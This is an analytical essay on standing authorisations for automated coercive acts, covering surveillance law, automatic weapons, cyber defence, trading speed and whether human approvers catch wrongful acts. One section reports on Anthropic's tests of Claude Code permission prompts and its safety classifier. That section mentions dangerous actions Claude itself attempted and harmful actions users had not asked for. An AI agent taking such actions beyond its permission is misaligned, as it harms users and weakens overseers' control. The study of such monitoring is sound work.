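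Ghanem predicts that when there are many acts, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one, because approvers stop paying attention. Ghanem's article reports no experiment to test this. The prediction is plausible for a repeated fault, which a single example can reveal, but much less plausible for unrelated errors, because a 10% sample contains only about 10% of them. The auditor also finds those errors only after the computers have gone offline.

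### Yearly approval of surveillance

Since 2008, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has given American intelligence agencies a standing authorisation to compel American communications companies to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners abroad. The law shows how a court can approve a very large class of intrusions in advance, although these are not automated coercive acts, because people choose the targets.

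The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains the procedure. Once a year, the director and the Attorney General send a special court a description of the broad categories of intelligence they want, such as counterterrorism, along with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The court decides whether all this complies with the law and the Fourth Amendment, but does not approve individual targets. An analyst chooses each target and writes down the factual reasons, and the Justice Department later reviews every targeting decision by the National Security Agency. The court receives reports of violations throughout the year and can restrict or end the programme.

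The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI counted 606 targets that year under the FISA powers that require individual court orders. If a judge spent an hour on each Section 702 target, the court would need about 175 full-time judges.

The move to yearly approval under Section 702 lowered the standard for each target as well as changing the workload. For an individual order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, an analyst needs only a reasonable expectation that a foreigner abroad has foreign intelligence information or will communicate it. A benefits agency could lower its standard in the same way without quite noticing, if it approved a score above which payments stop instead of having caseworkers decide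 each case.

The worst violations came after collection. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans in contact with a target, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. The online encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for protesters, journalists and members of Congress. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread". Even Himes, a Democratic congressman who supports the law, refers in a fact sheet to the FBI's "poor record of compliance".

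The FBI's record has improved a great deal since then. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post in favour of renewal, summarises a study in which the staff of a federal privacy board found that the FBI followed the search rules 98.5% of the time and that over 99% of targeting decisions complied with the rules. But Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number of searches may be much higher. Compliance rates also don't measure whether the rules allowed too much.

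Supporters of standing authorisation can cite these figures, but the improvement came with much closer checking of individual acts. Congress tightened the rules in 2024. An FBI office now reviews every search for an American's data, and the Justice Department audits the searches weekly. This checking is manageable for 7,413 searches a year, or about 20 a day. The reforms can't explain the whole decline in searches, because the number had already halved by 2023. The privacy board's staff also worried that agents might now avoid searches they ought to make.

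Courts disagree about whether these searches need individual approval. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to require a warrant for each one, unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that the case is on appeal. CSIS's *Section 702* presents the opposing view that the government doesn't need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can read a suspect's tax return. The surveillance court has taken this view four times.

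Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued because the court had reportedly approved another year of it in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing approvals remain valid until they run out. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the current approval runs out on 17 March 2027. In early December 2026, Congress was still debating whether to renew the law and whether to add a warrant requirement. Without renewal, the government will generally have to seek an individual order for each target.

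### The general-warrant objection

The strongest objection to standing authorisations is that a broad one amounts to a general warrant, which lets officers search without naming a particular person or place. An authorisation to freeze "any account that scores above 0.9" also names no one. British officers in colonial America used general warrants and similar documents called writs of assistance to search homes for evidence, which is why the Fourth Amendment requires particular descriptions.

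Defenders of class approval can point out that general warrants were dangerous largely because they gave officers so much discretion. An officer could search the house of a personal enemy, whereas software applies the same test to every account. This argument is good when people can read the test, but weaker when the system has learned its test from data, because the official who approves the system may not know whom the test singles out. The people who choose the data and the threshold also have discretion, and they can use it against thousands of people at once.

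A narrow scope helps most when it limits the grounds for acting as well as the acts themselves. The hospital's authorisation names two kinds of behaviour that an auditor can look for in the records. If it covered "any workstation the software flags as infected", each update from the supplier could change its scope without anyone at the hospital agreeing. Ghanem requires a human decision whenever an organisation retrains or replaces a model, which largely solves this problem. Section 702's categories are much broader, and a description such as "foreign governments and related entities" would do little to limit an automated system.

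Expiry makes someone reconsider only if the authority really ends. Section 702 surveillance, for example, may continue for nine months after the law lapsed. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) also describes a plan by the law's supporters to renew it without a separate debate, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The hospital can make sure its own authorisation ends on time by having the software return to human confirmation on the ninetieth day. It should set the renewal meeting a few weeks earlier, so that the authorisation doesn't run out during an attack.

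Publishing the rules would let outsiders challenge them in advance, which the victims of a general warrant could not easily do. The timing of publication also matters. The surveillance court approved most of the 2025 procedures in March 2025, and the government published them in September, about halfway through the year they covered. The government had still not published the March 2026 order in early December. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a thief who knows the exact score that triggers a freeze can stay just below it. But a bank would not help thieves much by publishing the kinds of acts its software may perform, the maximum length of a freeze, the number of freezes and the way to complain.

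### Caps on the number of intrusions

Scope, expiry and publicity don't limit how many people an authorisation affects. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose capping the number of searches and seizures each police department may make in a given period. They argue that requiring suspicion is no longer enough, partly because so much everyday conduct now counts as a minor crime that officers can nearly always find grounds for suspicion. They read the Fourth Amendment's history as showing that it limits the overall capacity of the police as well as the grounds for each search.

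Their argument seems even stronger for software, which isn't limited by the number of officers available. An agency that connects a program to more data will usually find more people who look suspicious, and Section 702 does not cap the number of targets.

A budget is meant to be tight enough to make the agency choose its strongest cases. The hospital's hourly cap, by contrast, is there to contain a malfunction, and the software should never reach it in a normal week. Suppose the imaginary program that froze 900 criminals' accounts and 999 honest ones had a budget of 900 freezes. If its highest scores are the most reliable, it might freeze 700 criminal accounts and 200 honest ones, which would spare 799 honest customers but miss 200 criminals. If the scores don't help distinguish criminal from honest accounts among these 1,899, it would freeze about 427 criminal accounts and 473 honest ones,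 with the same share of mistakes as before.

A budget can run out. An agency that has used all its freezes by the twentieth of the month can't stop a theft on the twenty-first, however clear the evidence. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would allow more searches if the police show a real need, and would let departments save unused searches or borrow from a later period. These adjustments are sensible, but the budget no longer limits anything if every request for more succeeds. An outside body should therefore decide on the requests and publish how many it grants.

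Budgets could encourage unnecessary acts, because a department that fears a smaller budget next year has a reason to use up this year's searches. Letting it save unused searches reduces that incentive. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson distinguish budgets from police quotas, which set a minimum number of stops or arrests and have led to excessive policing.

A budget also does not help someone the software wrongly selects within the limit. The woman who sold her car needs a prompt hearing however many freezes came before hers that month.

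## Does the act have to happen at machine speed?

A budget limits how many accounts an agency's software can freeze, but each freeze still happens before anyone has looked at the case. The usual justification is that the act can't wait. Sometimes this is true, because an opponent or the laws of physics leave only seconds to act. Sometimes an organisation, or whoever writes its rules, has chosen a fast process because it is profitable or convenient. Sometimes there are more cases than the staff can get through, although any one of them could wait.

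We can tell these apart by asking what would happen if one act waited ten minutes for a competent person to examine it while all the others went ahead. If a ship's gun waits ten minutes, the incoming missile hits the ship. If a benefits agency delays one decision by ten minutes, nobody notices. An agency with 50,000 such decisions may still be unable to check them all, but that is because it has too few staff. Chosen speed is harder to spot, because waiting does cause a loss. A trading firm that pauses for ten minutes misses the trade, but only because the exchange's rules reward whoever arrives first.

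### Guns and interceptors on automatic

Missile defence is the strongest case of an act that has to happen at machine speed. Because of the curve of the earth, a radar mounted 20 metres up cannot detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and one at twice the speed of sound in about 40 seconds. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a last defence at a range of roughly 1.5 kilometres. When a missile is that close, the crew has between two and five seconds before impact. In January 2024 a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the American destroyer Gravely, which used its Phalanx against it.

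The crew chooses the gun's mode beforehand. In manual mode, the Phalanx finds and tracks a target and recommends firing, but a sailor has to give the command. In automatic mode, it uses a target's speed and course to determine whether the target is a threat, fires, and checks whether the target has been destroyed. The operator can still order it to hold fire or take it out of automatic mode, but may not have time to do either before a particular shot. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx fired automatically at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

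Switching the ship's gun to automatic is a standing authorisation to fire, and the captain seldom has to make that decision in seconds. The captain usually knows minutes or hours ahead that the ship is entering dangerous waters, and can turn automatic fire off after leaving them. The need to fire at machine speed therefore justifies automatic fire only while an attack is likely.

The American army's Patriot system shows what can happen when the permission is too wide. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a small crew in a control vehicle. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends targets and the crew decides whether to launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at radar tracks that meet its criteria unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

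The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked its usual links to headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile.

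A person approved that shot, so the machine's autonomy alone does not explain the mistake. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. The urgency was part of the error, because a crew has only a minute to decide about an incoming missile but no such deadline for an aircraft returning home. A crew that relies on the computer to identify an object also relies on it to work out how much time they have.

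Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, described the episode in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer who wanted to prepare for a possible launch ordered the battery to ready its launchers, but the computer was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

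The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but the attack in 2003 was far less intense than the one the army had set up its defences for. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate per aircraft could lead to a death.

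### The American exemption for urgent defence

American policy treats forced speed as a special case. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the armed forces receive them.

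Systems that defend a base or vehicle with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks" can skip this senior review. A saturation attack uses more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one at a time. An operator must supervise the system, which may target only equipment, not people. The system must still meet the directive's other requirements, such as realistic testing and clear procedures for switching it off. The military must also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

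The directive never requires a person to approve each shot, even for weapons that go through the full review. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that human judgment is best exercised before anyone deploys the weapon. The exemption therefore affects only how senior the people who approve a type of weapon must be.

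The limit to equipment also protects fewer people than one might expect, because equipment can have people inside, as the Tornado did with its two-man crew. The 2012 version of the policy already barred the U.S. Department of Defense from using the exemption to select humans as targets, and covered only the defence of installations and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version added another exemption for systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it would make armed robots easier to develop. There may be good reasons to protect an expensive drone, but the new exemption applies even though the defended vehicle has no crew and the attack need not be urgent.

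The policy may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, especially if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The Patriot shootings are a fair example of that danger.

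Congress might settle some of this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would put the existing review process into law and require ways for an operator to intervene or end an attack, records of how each system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

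### Seconds and hours in cyber defence

The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, and in civilian networks each organisation mostly decides for itself how far its defences may act alone. In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a fairly cautious view in a blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture.

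In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for two reasons. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defender's program often gets no clear signal of whether it has succeeded. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive action affects the defender's own live systems. A faulty patch, for example, could cut off all remote staff. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. He advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats for analysts, and says that making autonomous defensive actions safe is still an unsolved problem.

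Taken literally, prior authorisation means approving each act, and some containment can't wait for that. In 2022 the security company Splunk timed ten families of ransomware as they encrypted nearly 100,000 files on a test computer. The median was about 43 minutes, but the fastest, LockBit, took under six minutes, or about 280 files a second. At that rate, LockBit would encrypt about 8,400 files during a 30-second review. Spreading to other computers tends to take longer. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that criminal intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move beyond the first computer they broke into, though the fastest took 51 seconds. AI has probably shortened these times since.

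The need for speed therefore varies between steps in the same response:

| Step | What waiting costs | Can it wait for an analyst? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a program that is encrypting files | Up to hundreds of files a second | No |
| Cutting an infected workstation off the network | The attacker may reach other computers, usually in minutes but sometimes in under one | Sometimes |
| Suspending a stolen login | The attacker keeps whatever access it gives | For a few minutes, if someone is on duty |
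| Changing a firewall rule that a business service depends on | A route into the network stays open | Usually |
| Patching a server | The weakness remains | Usually, if staff can restrict access to the server in the meantime |

The NCSC also suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, stopping one program on one office computer seems reasonable to automate, since it affects a single user and staff can restart the program. Chismon's examples of dangerous actions are patches and firewall changes, most of which can wait. A sensible reading of the advice would keep human approval for those and allow a few narrow, reversible steps to happen immediately, although this is looser than having a person weigh every action.

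The NCSC's plans go further than its advice. *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* (The Record) reports that it is designing a national defence system, partly because it expects attackers to "move at machine speed". AI has already let attackers cut some of their preparation from weeks to minutes. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes plans that include automated blocking across the whole country. The reach of such a block is a problem, because one wrong entry could cut off a legitimate service for everybody. Faster preparation by attackers mostly means that defenders have to find and fix weaknesses sooner. It doesn't by itself mean that they must block things in seconds, and a team that has a day to do what once took a month may still have time to ask someone for approval.

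### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how easily people confuse a high volume of strikes with urgency. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington on whether people can keep up.

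The 86-second figure is the average gap between strikes, not the review time for each target, since many people can work on different targets at the same time. If 100 teams had shared the work during those 24 hours, each target could have had about 2 hours and 24 minutes of review. Analysts could also have started before the war. Ten teams working around the clock for the previous 30 days could have spent about seven hours on each of 1,000 targets. But some targets may have got only a few seconds, if the list grew quickly or the reviewers just clicked through it. We can't tell from the rate of strikes which of these happened without knowing the number of reviewers, when they started, and how long they spent on each target.

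Commanders have reasons to strike many targets at once, because an enemy who survives the first hour can move missile launchers, hide commanders and fire back. But only the strikes need to be simultaneous, and people can still approve them one by one in the preceding days. A mobile launcher that appears without warning is an exception, because it may be gone in ten minutes. A building stays where it is, but the people inside can change, so an approval from last week needs a fresh check shortly before the strike.

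One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

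If a human did decide, the strike was not an automated coercive act, and the reported causes don't show that anyone was too slow to stop it. Staff could have corrected old intelligence about a fixed building before the war, and anyone who ignored a warning had received it. The number of targets may have left too little time to act on what people knew. That would be a throughput problem, which the armed forces could have dealt with by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets a day.

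CSIS argues that software such as Maven should count as a weapon system when it can select and strike targets without further human intervention. The directive's definition already depends on what a system does, but officials tend to apply it to drones and munitions. CSIS's proposal would apply the same testing rules to the software where targeting decisions happen. But CSIS also wants more autonomy, because people can't process the amount of data that large numbers of drones produce. One small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people. This is a real constraint, especially for armies short of soldiers, but it is again an argument from volume and doesn't show that any particular strike is too urgent for a person to consider.

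### Speed that the rules create

Each trading firm sees the race for speed as forced on it, because a firm that slows down alone loses to the others. But exchanges and their regulators can slow every firm at once, and some have done so.

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. The delay gives IEX time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can take advantage of an outdated price. American rules require exchanges to make their prices available immediately, and rival firms argued that a deliberate delay broke those rules. The SEC approved the exchange in 2016, and its staff decided that delays under a millisecond were too small to matter under the rules.

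Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied two investments that track the S&P 500 index and so should move together. When one moved first, a fast trader could profit from the gap. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same, so years of spending on speed had changed who won the money without removing the opportunity.

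Their solution is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them all at one price where supply meets demand. Arriving first within an interval gives no advantage. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if news breaks in the last 100 microseconds before the auction, which is one-thousandth of the interval, so firms would have to compete mainly on price. If only one exchange adopted batch auctions, it could lose customers to those that trade continuously, and some traders value being able to trade at any instant. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long used repeated auctions, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

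Neither reform slows trading to human speed. A tenth of a second is less than half the time people need to press a button when they see a light. Giving a person time to act is a separate aim from ending the race for speed, and it needs a far longer delay.

Payments can allow such a delay. Stolen money moves through several accounts in minutes because banks and governments built payment systems that deliver it in seconds. Since October 2025, the European Union has required banks in the euro area to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. This helps people with urgent bills, but it also helps thieves and pushes banks towards deciding automatically which payments to stop.

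British rules make an exception to the payment deadline for suspicious cases. Before October 2024, banks normally had to complete a payment by the end of the next working day, which often left little time to investigate. Since then, the 72-hour hold has given them longer, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer, and only for as long as they need to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. They must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it unless the law forbids this, and must pay any interest or charges that result from the delay.

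Even so, a wrong hold could make someone miss a house purchase. A hold also works only before the money leaves. Once a thief is passing the payment on, the next bank again has only minutes to act, unless it too can hold the money.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

States could in principle agree to slow down weapons, much as an exchange can slow down traders. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A conference of its 128 member states ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without deciding to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, JURIST reports, a group of government experts will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the drafting ends.

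Most governments wanted more, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how delegates weakened the text overnight. They changed a mandate to "negotiate" a protocol into one to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

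The two sides also use different words for what they want from people. The United States asks for "appropriate" human judgment in its policy, and Britain has used the phrase "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian army website, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used that phrase again in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), during the conference, and afterwards regretted the failure to agree on negotiations.

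The Red Cross position leaves room for missile defence. Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict well enough, and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons if there were limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, how many attacks they make, and where armed forces use them. A human would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles could meet these conditions without anyone approving each shot, so the need for fast defences is not a good argument against the kind of treaty the Red Cross wants.

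Supporters of wider autonomy have better arguments than speed. One is that jamming can break the link between a drone and its operator, and then nobody can approve a strike however much time there is. War on the Rocks gives unreliable communications in a possible Pacific war as a reason for autonomous weapons. Losing the link is less of a problem if a person has chosen a fixed target before launch, but it is a serious one if the drone has to find its own target.

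CSIS adds that Russia is already using an autonomous drone in Ukraine and learning from each attack, so a country that waits will fall behind. A shared rule could remove that pressure if everyone followed it. But nobody can make every army's software wait the way an exchange can make every order pass through its cable, and an army could remove a limit with an update that other countries never see. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch warned in 2023 that national rules such as the American directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. If so, each government will find more of its decisions urgent because its rivals have built faster weapons.

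## Do human approvers catch wrongful acts?

Prior approval protects people only if the approver stops wrongful acts. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had approved the launch themselves, with only about a minute to decide. Approvers with more time and less danger might do better. A benefits agency can hold a decision for a day, and an air force can spend a week checking a building before bombing it.

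Evidence on whether human approvers catch wrongful acts is scarce, because organisations record approvers' decisions but seldom find out whether those decisions were right. The most detailed records come from judges in Utah, who decide whether the police may carry out a search.

### Three minutes for a warrant

In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (Harvard Law Review, June 2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied more than 33,000 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The officer fills in a form, and the system alerts the judge on call, who opens the application and decides. The system records the time of each step to the second. The researchers measured the time between the judge opening the application and deciding on it, which excludes the wait in the queue but includes any time the judge spent editing the warrant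 or answering the phone. If the timestamps are accurate, the judge spent no longer than this reading the application.

The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took 60 seconds or less. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved over 93% at first submission and 98% in the end. Applications to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, which are nearly identical, explain only part of the speed. Judges approved half of them in under two minutes, but excluding them raised the median for approved applications by only 21 seconds.

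Judges also spent about as long on short applications as on long ones. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that this suggests "a perfunctory reading" (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*). One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock, night-time raid based on almost 2,700 words of facts, which an average adult would need about 11 minutes to read.

Utah's courts dispute the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary says it pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication and the researchers did not make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary puts the average review at about 12 minutes. This figure conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because a few long reviews can raise an average without affecting the median. If nine reviews take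 three minutes and a tenth takes an hour and a half, the median is three minutes and the average is nearly 12. After removing 17 extreme cases, the researchers found an average of about nine minutes.

A fault in the clock would matter more. Some judges had reported that the software threw them out mid-review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but acknowledged that their version of the data would probably not show it.

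We would also expect quick approval if, as Bar-Gill and Friedman suggest, officers don't apply when they expect a refusal. Prosecutors also review some applications before a judge sees them. The researchers accept that these filters may explain much of the approval rate. They probably don't explain all of it, because some judges approved nearly everything while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Several officers said they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If this was common, the lenient judges were receiving weaker applications and approving them anyway.

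The 98% figure leaves out some useful refusals. Out of every 1,000 applications, about 69 failed at first, and judges later approved about 50 of those. If the officer had added a missing fact or narrowed the search, the first refusal was useful, even though the application counts as approved. The researchers could not check how often this happened because they had no access to the text of refused applications.

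The researchers read 231 approved applications, chosen at random. Most seemed justified, but several had a weak basis or were too broad. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would prove. A separate sample of very fast approvals included a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without naming the phone's owner, which the judge had spent 39 seconds on. The researchers measured how quickly Utah's judges decide but give no count of bad warrants, so we don't know what share of bad applications the judges catch.

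### One dangerous command per session

Measuring how often approvers catch wrongful requests requires knowing which requests are wrongful, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code would normally ask its user for permission before running a command, as the Dordogne hospitals' security software did in confirmation mode.

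Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

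Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits what engineers call approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying attention to them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two groups were different people. Someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, and may have been careless from the start.

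Fatigue also can't explain why five in six testers missed the command early on. Automation bias may be part of the reason, since it can affect approvers from the first request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

Anthropic's case-by-case comparison found that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Those six were only about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, well below the testers' overall catch rate, so people and software were probably missing some of the same difficult cases. An agency that puts a human approver behind a good automatic check may gain much less than it expects.

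The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to freezes or benefit decisions, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it.

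Anthropic's figures from real use partly address this objection. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why the classifier would become the default. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It describes a test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic wrote that the classifier should not replace careful human review on important systems, although the later experiment suggests that much human review isn't careful.

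Officials who have to approve freezes might catch even fewer mistakes than the testers did. The planted coding commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester who read one knew enough to refuse it, but a wrongful freeze often looks just like a justified one, as with the woman who sold her car. However, an agency can employ approvers who have no other job, while permission prompts interrupt people who are trying to write software.

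Ordinary people did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 Americans from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. Some of the misses were hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Participants also had few requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were bad, a much higher share than in most real systems.

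### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. Both explanations are plausible, but the approval rate is poor evidence for either because most of the commands are safe.

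A manager who sees only approval rates could easily fail to tell a perfect reviewer from a poor one, or from one who approves everything without looking. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and so approves 99.9% of requests. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, and never refuses a safe one, lets through between eight and nine of the 10 and approves 99.99%. The reviewer who doesn't look approves 100%.

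A lower approval rate doesn't show that reviewers catch dangerous requests either. A reviewer who refuses one request in 20 at random approves 95% and still lets through nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones. At Claude Code's rate, users would refuse 300 of the 10,000 requests, at least 290 of them for reasons other than danger. The Utah figures have the same weakness. If 2% of applications deserved refusal, judges who approved 98% could have refused exactly those applications or the wrong ones.

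Comparing reviewers also requires counting the safe requests they block. At its 89% catch rate, the classifier would stop about nine of the 10 dangerous requests. In Anthropic's earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, a rate that would block about 40 safe requests here. A wrong block does little harm to a coding agent's work, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. But each freeze that a check wrongly blocks may let a thief get away with the money.

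### Reviews of a few seconds

Two older reports describe approval that takes seconds, in settings where mistakes can ruin or end lives. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to check claims against a list of the diagnoses it accepted for each test or procedure. Company doctors then signed refusals in batches. They refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

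Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and denied nobody care, because the review came after treatment. Even on Cigna's account, a refusal could leave the patient with the bill. Patients sued that year, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue.

A rule that only required a human decision would have changed little at Cigna, because a doctor already signed the refusals. MACPAC's proposal for Medicaid goes further because it would require the reviewer to consider the individual patient's needs, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

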